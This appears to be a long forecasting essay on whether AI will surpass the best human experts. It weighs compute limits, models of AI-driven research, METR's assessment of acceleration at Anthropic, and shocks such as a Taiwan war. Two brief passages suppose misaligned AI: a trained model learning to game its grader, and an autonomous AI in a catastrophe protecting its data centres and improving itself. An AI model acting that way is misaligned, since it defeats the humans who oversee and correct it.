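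$$\frac{\ln 1.4 + \ln 3}{\ln 3.3 + \ln 3} \approx 0.63$$

An improvement that used to take 12 months would take about 19. If algorithms improve tenfold each year, it would take about 16 months, because compute would then contribute a smaller share of progress.

This probably understates the slowdown, because the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms also use compute. If algorithms improved at half their former rate on the logarithmic scale, the same improvement would take about 31 months. So if spending stopped growing, progress could become much slower, but it would stop only if chips and algorithms also stopped improving.

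Another reason Ord expects a slowdown is that scaling up reinforcement learning has become more expensive. Companies started from almost nothing, so at first they could increase it enormously without spending much more in total. When reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a training budget, using ten times as much raises the total cost by 9%. Once it makes up half, using ten times as much makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Some recent progress may therefore have come from a low-cost increase that companies can't repeat.

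The timing of the recent progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The best evidence against an imminent slowdown comes from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. After eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, it reported in November that it saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. This is consistent with Ord's arithmetic, which concerns what happens when companies can no longer multiply their budgets.

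### Learning on the job

More compute may not be enough if current systems lack some ability that experts have. Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text. The child has used that data to learn how objects and people behave, which text describes only partially. LeCun therefore wants systems that use video and other sensory data to learn a "world model", an internal simulation that lets them predict the consequences of their actions.

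Recent results count against part of this view. GPT-6 Astra matched humans on the unfamiliar interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 when it had suitable supporting software. One might have expected these puzzles to require the kind of intelligence LeCun says language models lack. Current models have also had far more practice at solving problems than predicting text alone would provide.

But LeCun's criticism still applies to learning on the job, which current models do badly. Writing notes and rereading them helps a model somewhat, but not with skills that are hard to put into words.

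If somebody solved this problem, AI would probably gain an advantage over people rather than just catch up with them. Ten thousand copies of one system working for a month would accumulate over 800 years of experience, and each copy could use all of it. LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by another route, so if he is right about language models, progress would probably be delayed while the field changes direction.

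### Reliability over long work

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI field, objected to METR's graph of rising time horizons. He praised the care that went into the 107 software problems behind it but rejected ranking them all by how long they take people. One problem, writing a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, takes an expert almost 24 hours, but another task could take just as long and be difficult in a completely different way. Marcus also ridiculed a forecast that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks that take people more than an hour.

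The horizons have risen much higher since then, to at least 16 hours by METR's May 2026 estimate. That makes it harder to call the trend meaningless, but METR's tasks are mostly tidy software problems, so the rise doesn't show who was right about messy ones. Marcus has long wanted developers to combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. The Riemann proof arguably supports him, because a language model proposed the steps and a rule-based program checked them.

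Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated from other test scores that Claude Mythos Preview should succeed 50% of the time at tasks of around 40 hours, but 80% of the time only at tasks of around 6 hours. Ord's model, which assumes a constant chance of a fatal mistake, would put the 80% figure at about 13 hours, so on Todd's estimate reliability falls even faster as tasks get longer.

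Even in Ord's model, a system that completes a task half the time is still far from doing it reliably. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 50% horizon about 69 times as long as the task. For a 40-hour task, that is about 2,760 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,760-hour one would take about two years if the horizon doubled every four months, and over three and a half years if it doubled every seven.

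Checking could shorten this considerably. If a second system caught nine out of ten fatal mistakes in time to fix them, only a tenth as many would ruin the task, and the horizon would be ten times as long. Systems can check software well because they can run it and see whether it works. Checking is harder in work such as diplomacy, where a mistake may not become visible until the other side walks out.

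### Training without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt. Software can check thousands of mathematical proofs overnight, but people can't grade peace treaties in such numbers. Another AI could grade the treaties, as long as the model being trained doesn't learn to write ones that merely look good to the grader.

In some fields, developers can check a model's predictions against past events. They can give a model only the information available in 2015, ask it who would win an election in 2016, and grade its answer immediately. This works only if the model didn't learn the result in training. It also doesn't work for decisions nobody made, such as a policy a government didn't choose, because there is no outcome to check against.

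Other knowledge comes only from slow experiments. Suppose that a share $w$ of the time in a research project goes to waiting for results and that AI does the rest $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

If half of the time is spent waiting, $S$ cannot exceed 2, however fast the AI thinks. The AI may still save time by choosing better experiments or running several at once.

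Slow experiments delay human experts as much as AI, so they don't protect the experts' lead. An expert has an advantage only in knowledge that AI developers don't have, such as what a chemist remembers about hundreds of failed reactions that she never published. To catch up, AI has to obtain the chemist's records or do similar work itself. This could take years in some fields, but it is hard to see why it would be impossible in any of them.

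### When AI does AI research

People who expect progress to continue often accept that these obstacles are real but think AI will increasingly do the research that overcomes them. Chalmers assumed that each gain in the ability to build AI would produce at least a proportionate further gain. Economists can study when that assumption holds. Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, and a simplified version of it shows the main point.

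Let $A$ be the capability of AI, $g$ its growth rate and $R$ the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

$$g = k\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It is often below 1, because twice as many researchers may partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder further progress becomes as AI improves. If a fixed number of people do all the research, $R$ stays constant, and growth slows down as $A$ rises.

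Now suppose that AI does the research and that effort rises in proportion to its capability. Replacing $R$ with a multiple of $A$ gives

$$g \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

so each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. The table compares an example of each, assuming that the first doubling takes one year.

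| | $\lambda-\beta = 0.1$ | $\lambda-\beta = -0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling | 1.07 times the original | 0.87 times the original |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the original | A quarter of the original |
| Time for ten doublings | About 7.5 years | About 20 years |

In the first case, capability becomes infinite after about 15 years. This is impossible in reality, so the exponents would have to change at some point. In the second, progress slows but never stops, and AI eventually reaches any fixed level. Slowing progress could therefore still produce general superiority if today's systems are within a few doublings of it, but if they are thirty doublings away, it would take more than 420 years.

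So Good's intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI did all of the research.

### AI researchers need chips too

The simple model leaves out experiments. AI researchers often have to train an AI model to test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a product, and the rest for final training runs.

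Suppose that $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.7$, which gives the accelerating case above, but that research effort now depends equally on AI's capability and the compute $E$ available for experiments:

$$R = A^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

If $E$ stays fixed, doubling $A$ raises effort by only about 41%. The exponent on $A$ in the growth rate falls from 0.1 to $0.4 - 0.7 = -0.3$, so each doubling of $A$ multiplies the rate by 0.81, and progress slows down instead of speeding up. If cleverness can't substitute for experiments at all, the exponent falls to $-0.7$ and each doubling multiplies the rate by about 0.62.

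Nobody knows how well cleverness can substitute for compute, and Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to estimate it was inconclusive. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need, and a good researcher may learn more from ten experiments than a poor one learns from a hundred. But an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers still need to run some tests that use a lot of compute.

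Companies can also buy more chips as better AI brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include these purchases in a larger version of their model, where they can sustain acceleration that research alone could not. They expect this process to work more slowly, and it would eventually run into the limits on money, electricity and factories.

### Is progress already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. This happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the percentage gain in algorithms from 1% more research effort, in research effort from 1% more capability, and in capability from 1% better algorithms. In the simplified model, the first number is $\lambda/\beta$ and the other two are 1, so the condition is again that $\lambda$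 exceeds $\beta$.

The first number is hard to estimate. Over a period of steady growth, one can divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. If effort has grown about threefold a year, in line with staff and chips, the value is 1 if algorithms also improve threefold a year, about 2.1 if they improve tenfold, and about 0.8 if they improve 2.5 times. This range is too wide to settle the most basic question about the feedback.

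To get a rough answer anyway, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that each extra point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using productivity gains reported by AI engineers, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at 15%.

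They concluded in September 2026 that progress was not yet sustaining itself, but that the effect of each point had been growing and could pass the threshold soon. The 9% may be too high because it relies on engineers' self-reports, and it may already be out of date.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Seven weeks later, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the closest look any outsider has published at how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's team worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data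 on training compute, headcount and AI use.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main conclusion: Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence is mainly a comparison of two growth rates. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean that earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do, making their later progress look faster than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic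 tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute may still have contributed a lot to progress, but it contributed to the earlier, slower progress too. METR's guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If one divides a doubling in this proportion on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is

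$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

This agrees with Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), who interpret METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI and moved their forecasts forward largely because of it. They also point out that making all of a company's progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making its employees 1.7 times as productive. For instance, if progress grew with the square root of effort, effort would have to rise almost threefold.

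Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so the redactions are more a reason to be cautious about the exact figure than to dismiss it.

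### How Anthropic's own figures compare

Anthropic's public estimates were lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Its later document for Haiku 5.5 raised the estimate to 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

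The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

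The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Anthropic's August figure covers only the effect of AI, while METR's doubling includes every cause. If AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, METR's October estimate is also below a factor of 2 when counting only AI's effect, as Anthropic does.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier survey of 130 employees, which The Decoder describes, the median estimate was 4 times as productive, and Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower.

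The amount of code written suggests yet another result. Anthropic's developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents, but the company thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies that researchers have become more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the Riemann proof shows that AI can write a lot of superfluous code.

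A person could do their own work 12 times faster without the company making progress 12 times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making everything else 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. That is close to METR's estimate, though many other combinations of numbers would give the same result.

### Would faster progress reach every task?

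METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani explain that software or a language model can grade these tasks automatically, and that METR might be overstating the acceleration if AI is improving more slowly at messier tasks. Many of the tasks at which AI would have to surpass experts are messy.

Cunningham and colleagues analyse this possibility by separating the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities alone could speed up AI research. Each new system would be better at finding efficient algorithms but would improve only slowly at negotiation or management, because developers would lack suitable data. They think the tasks that benefit would probably include much of mathematics and programming.

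Even the acceleration in AI research could be temporary. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training still needs 50.5% as much compute as before, because the other process hasn't changed. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test, and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest.

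A doubling over one year could be a spurt of this kind or the start of a longer trend. McCandlish, summarising METR's findings, says that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that progress could by default accelerate further. METR saw no bottleneck that would end the acceleration within a year, though it changed its mind several times about the bottlenecks. Another year in which progress sped up without faster growth in compute would be better evidence of a longer trend, especially if scores also rose quickly on tasks that take months and that only experienced people can judge.

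## Which shocks could stop or delay it?

AI companies need advanced chips, electricity, money, skilled people and the knowledge those people share. A shock would have to cut off enough of these to stop anyone from building better systems. The most likely one is a war over Taiwan, which would probably add several years to the time AI takes to surpass the best human experts at every relevant task. Only a much less likely event, such as a nuclear war from which industry never recovered, would prevent this permanently.

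### A forecast that put numbers on the shocks

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate these risks. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, their figure for human cost. They listed ten conditions that would have to be met by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

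| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
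| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

All ten multiply to 0.4%. The last five alone give

$$0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.38$$

so a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI would still have a 62% chance of missing it. Without regulation, which is a decision rather than a shock, the chance of derailment is 46%. But the shocks aren't the main reason for the tiny overall figure, because the first five steps already multiply to about 1%.

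The forecast dates from June 2023, three months after the release of GPT-4. Its target is harder than general superiority, which doesn't require AI to be cheap or to control robots. If we keep only the estimates for the two steps about algorithms and learning and for avoiding the five possible derailments, the probability is about 9%. This adjustment is rough because each estimate assumed success at the steps before it.

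### Objections to multiplying ten steps

As with the earlier example of 100 tasks, a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this and tried to avoid it by making each estimate conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Critics doubted that this solved the problem.

The 30% chance that war derails progress relies heavily on Taiwan's importance to chip production. But an earlier step assumes that production has grown massively, and much of that growth would probably be elsewhere, so losing Taiwan would matter less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this criticism and thought they might have relied too much on the present distribution of factories. Regulation raises the same problem, because strict rules would probably also have slowed the development of the algorithms and chips that the earlier steps assume.

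The timing is confusing too. If the first five steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then when they do happen, it will usually be just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war or pandemic afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they meant shocks at any time before 2043, in a world that would otherwise have completed those steps in time. This answers the objection, but it also means they can't assume that advanced AI already exists when they estimate the risk of, say, an engineered pandemic.

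Success at one step can also make up for failure at another, as when better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Suppose a student takes five exams and has a 50% chance of beating the class average on each. If the results are independent, her chance of beating the average on all five is about 3%, but her chance of beating the class's average total score is still about 50%.

Finally, the list includes five unexpected setbacks but no unexpected boosts. An arms race, an economic boom or a breakthrough by an expensive early AGI could rescue a project that was behind schedule. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%, and at 1% each it rises to about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such cases was reasonable and would lead to much higher estimates.

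These objections weaken the overall figure more than they weaken the estimates for individual shocks. By themselves, the estimates for war, pandemic and depression imply a 40% chance of at least one derailment over 20 years, or about 2.5% a year.

### Why the arrival date matters

If the chance of a dislocating event is $r$ each year, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

| Yearly chance | Over 2 years | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
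|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 72% |

At a 2% yearly risk, the chance that a dislocating event comes before general superiority is about 4% if superiority is two years away, which is small enough to almost ignore, and about 40% if it is 25 years away. For someone who finds both dates equally likely, the chance is about 22%.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. For a war over Taiwan it almost certainly isn't.

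### What a war over Taiwan would cut off

Taiwan produces about 60% of the world's semiconductors and over 90% of the most advanced ones, according to Taiwanese foreign ministry figures cited in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. A single company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the advanced ones. Its factories need constant electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could stop production even if no missile hit a factory.

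Finding a chip manufacturer outside Taiwan would solve only part of the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, a new generation of AI hardware, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but their factories depend on Taiwanese materials and parts that could take years to replace.

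Chip production is gradually spreading beyond Taiwan. TSMC is investing $265 billion in factories in Arizona, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports, and President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new factories will matter soon enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

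But even a partial shift would help. If the output of AI chips is growing 3.3 times a year, as in the estimates above, losing 90% of it would set production back about two years, while losing two-thirds would set it back 11 months. The total delay would depend more on how quickly production could grow again. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that losing TSMC would delay transformative AGI by a handful of years, while more pessimistic estimates put the setback to the chip industry at a decade or more.

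A war would also cut funding for AI. At a hearing, one speaker warned that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression" because Beijing would cut off the supply of advanced chips (Defense One, 2025). The Western Journal cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade could cost industries that depend on chips up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue. Those industries include many of the companies that now pay for AI data centres.

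China might suffer less from the loss of TSMC. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop local companies from having their advanced chips made abroad, which would force them to manage without Taiwan anyway. A war could therefore cripple American AI while Chinese companies continued with weaker chips, and those companies could still build AI that surpasses the best human experts at every relevant task.

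### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan vary widely. McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* cites forecasters who put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%, though McGuire, who has a strong forecasting record on the war in Ukraine, prefers 25%. casens (2022) asked Metaculus users a similar question in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) covers any attack, blockade or invasion of the main island, but only over six months.

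| Event | Forecast | Chance | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War derails transformative AGI by 2043 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 30% | 1.8% |
| Invasion within ten years | Forecasters in McGuire and Ottinger | 37% | 4.5% |
| Full-scale invasion by 2028 | casens, as of November 2025 | 10% | About 5% |
| Full-scale blockade by 2035 | Metaculus, as of November 2025 | 70% | About 12% |
| Attack, blockade or invasion by May 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | 2% |

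The blockade forecast is hard to reconcile with RAND's. Both could be right if the danger rises steeply after 2026, but the blockade question had only 90 forecasters, so it deserves less weight.

US officials expect the danger to come later. In October 2026 they considered a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). China's anti-corruption campaign has delayed its military preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. If the ruling party, which champions a separate Taiwanese identity, wins again, the officials think China may increasingly consider using force. The Metaculus figure of 10% by 2028 is a year old and now seems too high.

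Suppose the risk of war is 1% a year for two years and 4% a year after that. The chance of war is then 2% over the first two years and 62% over 25 years. If AI surpassed experts by 2028, it would do so before most of that risk had built up.

AI progress could make war more likely. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that if Chinese leaders decide the United States is close to a breakthrough, they could look for ways to slow American AI. But *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war could easily come first for reasons unrelated to AI. Xi Jinping's reasons for wanting Taiwan long predate the AI race, so slowing the race wouldn't remove the danger.

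### What would keep running without new chips

A trained model is a file. One with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Many people around the world already have copies of openly released models. Published research would survive too, and so would data centres outside the war zone, as long as they had power.

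In the simple model from the previous section, suppose that algorithms still improve threefold a year, but that no new AI chips arrive and 10% of existing ones fail each year. Progress then continues at a fraction of its normal speed:

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 + \ln 3}{\ln 3.3 + \ln 3} \approx 0.43$$

In five years without new chips, AI would make just over two years' worth of normal progress, so it would fall about three years behind. If the shortage of compute for experiments also halved the rate of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, AI would fall about four years behind instead.

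This is optimistic in some ways. A government at war might take over the data centres, and chip production might need years to return to its old growth rate. The timing of the war also matters. When total AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. A war that began a year later would therefore leave the world with more than three times as much.

### Nuclear war

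McGuire estimates a 0.9% chance of a nuclear war over Taiwan by multiplying a 37% chance of invasion, a 50% chance that the United States intervenes, and a 5% chance that the fighting then escalates to nuclear weapons. The estimate would be 1.1% with the forecasters' 62% for US intervention, or 0.6% with McGuire's own 25% for an invasion. The 5% is the least reliable number because no two great powers with nuclear weapons have ever fought a large war against each other.

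A nuclear war would damage every input to AI at once. McGuire thinks even a limited one could kill hundreds of millions to billions of people. Power grids and ports would fail, and survivors would need food more urgently than better software. Chipmaking would be among the hardest industries to rebuild. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and each machine contains over 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in its workers' memories and private records.

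West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about ten years of the Second World War, but they had help from an almost undamaged American economy. After a worldwide nuclear war, there might be no such economy to help. Countries far from the fighting would still have universities and libraries, so recovery seems more likely than not, but it could take many decades.

### A severe pandemic

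A pandemic would affect AI mainly through its workers. Researchers can work from home, but chip factories and power stations need technicians on site. Deaths alone might do little damage, because AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. A company that doubles its staff every year would replace a loss of 10% in about two months, though with less experienced people. A pandemic would do far more damage if essential workers everywhere stayed away from their jobs for months.

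Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 10% chance that a pandemic would derail progress by 2043. They expected advanced AI to reduce the risk from natural pandemics but increase the risk from engineered ones. McGuire and Ottinger cite a 2023 study that asked experts and superforecasters about a more extreme event, a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Experts put the chance at 1.8% and superforecasters at 3.8%, or at most about 0.05% a year.

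### A financial collapse

A financial crash would cut off funding for AI, but the chips, factories and people would still be there. Creditors of a bankrupt AI company would sell its data centres, probably at a large discount.

If spending on AI chips suddenly halved, total AI computing power would still grow. The previous year's purchases made up about 70% of the total, so buying half as much would add 35%. If 10% of the old chips failed, the total would grow by a quarter, compared with more than tripling before the crash. Under the same simple model, progress would continue at between a third and a little over half of its normal speed. A depression would have to be very deep and last many years to do more than delay general superiority.

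### A catastrophe caused by AI

In the study that McGuire and Ottinger cite, experts gave a 12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2%. Their estimates for nuclear war were closer, at 8% and 4%. Neither group has much direct evidence about AI, because it has never caused anything like such a catastrophe.

The effect of a catastrophe involving AI on further AI development depends on whether a person or an AI system is in control. If a person used AI to design a pathogen or shut down power grids, AI development would suffer as it would from any other pandemic or power failure. But an AI system that acted on its own might protect the data centres and chip factories it relied on. It might also keep improving itself, in which case the catastrophe would not prevent AI from surpassing human experts and could make that happen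 sooner.

A smaller disaster might lead governments to ban further development. That would be a deliberate decision, even if a shock had prompted it.

### What earlier shocks did to computing

Large shocks have hit computing several times since the 1930s, and none of them stopped it.

| Shock | Size | Effect on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | About 3% of the world's population died | Governments paid for the first large electronic computers |
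| Dot-com crash, 2000–2002 | The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% | Chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and recovered by 2004 |
| Financial crisis, 2008–2009 | Deepest global recession since the 1930s | Chip sales fell by about 9% in 2009 and set a record in 2010 |
| Covid-19, 2020–2021 | About 15 million excess deaths | Chip sales grew in both years |

AI research also continued through the more recent crises. In 2009, researchers presented ImageNet, the dataset on which neural networks had their breakthrough in 2012. OpenAI released GPT-3 in the first spring of the Covid-19 pandemic, and DeepMind presented a greatly improved AlphaFold that November. The pandemic chip shortage mostly hurt carmakers and other buyers of cheaper chips.

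The war in Iran in 2026 was a more direct test of modern AI's supply chains. Epoch AI wrote in April that the war had disrupted around 10% of the world's oil supply, along with exports of natural gas and of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Iran had also struck a few data centres in the Gulf. AI systems still improved quickly through the rest of the year. Losing a few data centres is minor compared with losing Taiwan's chip production, so this mainly shows that a regional war need not seriously disrupt AI progress.

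The AI winters did more harm to AI than any of these crises, although the rest of the world was doing comparatively well. Funders had lost faith in AI specifically, whereas in 2008 they had less money for everything. Britain stopped supporting AI research at most of its universities after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987. Some researchers carried on through the winters with little money. In 1989, during the second winter, LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits.

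We can't learn much from history about bigger shocks, because the world has never had a nuclear war between great powers or lost its main source of an essential technology overnight. Chipmaking was also less concentrated in the past. In 2008 several companies made leading-edge chips, whereas Taiwan now makes over 90% of them.

### Would a war speed AI up?

A war might speed up AI development, and the Second World War is the best evidence for this. British engineers built Colossus to break German codes, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, a computer with about 18,000 valves, to calculate the paths of shells. Neither government would have spent so much on computers in peacetime. A war between the United States and China would give both governments strong reasons to put money and talent into AI for weapons, intelligence and cyber attacks, and to worry less about safety.

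But the engineers of the 1940s could get the parts they needed, because radio manufacturers were already making millions of valves in factories across several countries. A government today couldn't quickly get a thousand times more AI computing power if the main chip factories were under blockade, because new ones take years to build. Military rivalry would speed AI up most if it left the chip supply intact, as in a tense arms race without fighting.

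War can also destroy or hide the technology it produces. In 1943 Allied bombs destroyed the Z3, a programmable computer Konrad Zuse had built in Berlin. Britain dismantled most of its Colossus machines after the war and kept them secret until the 1970s, so other engineers couldn't learn from them. A government that took over AI research might stop its scientists from publishing, which would slow everyone else down.

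### Delay or prevention

A high chance of a shock doesn't imply a long delay. Suppose general superiority needs another 25 years of normal progress, that a dislocating event has a 2% chance of happening in each of them, and that each such event costs five years. There is a 40% chance of at least one, but the average delay is only

$$25 \times 0.02 \times 5 = 2.5 \text{ years}$$

To permanently prevent AI from surpassing the best human experts at every relevant intellectual task, a shock would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuilt an advanced economy. The second outcome is hard to rule out. Survivors would have less easily accessible coal and oil than people had in 1800, but they would have books, scrap metal and the knowledge that computers are possible.

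If one in twenty dislocating events did such permanent damage, the chance of permanent prevention would be 0.1% a year, or about 2.5% over 25 years and 0.2% over two. One in twenty is only a guess, but even if it were one in five, the chance over 25 years would be below 10%, compared with a 40% chance of some dislocating event.

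## Could governments and companies choose to stop?

Governments and companies could probably prevent general superiority without a disaster forcing them to, so the claim that only a dislocating event could prevent it is too strong. But nothing they had done by December 2026 came close to preventing it. AI companies had paused some of their training for days or weeks, and governments had agreed to share information. A lasting stop would require the United States and China to give up something both see as a strategic advantage, and to keep checking on each other indefinitely. Stopping for 20 years and then starting again would only delay the outcome.

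### What a lasting stop would take

Stopping one company would achieve little because its competitors are close behind. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that Chinese models tend to trail them by six to 12 months at most. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would probably reach the same point within months. If every American company closed, a Chinese one might reach it about a year later, though it could take longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, a practice that Amodei wants to curb.

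A ban would be easier to sustain because so few developers are near the frontier. Suppose each party to a ban has a 1% chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others, and one defector is enough to end it. A ban with two parties has a 60% chance of lasting 25 years, while a ban with ten has an 8% chance.

The parties also need to limit something they can measure. Ideas and model files are hard to track, but advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and large data centres use as much electricity as a small city. Most proposals therefore limit chips or the computing used for training. Better algorithms weaken such limits by getting more out of the same chips, so a lasting ban also has to restrict research or keep lowering the limit. Each government needs a way to verify what the other is doing, because neither would trust the other's assurances.

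### What companies and governments have tried

| Step | Date | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Asks for a stop, binds nobody |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | Asks for a slower pace, binds nobody |
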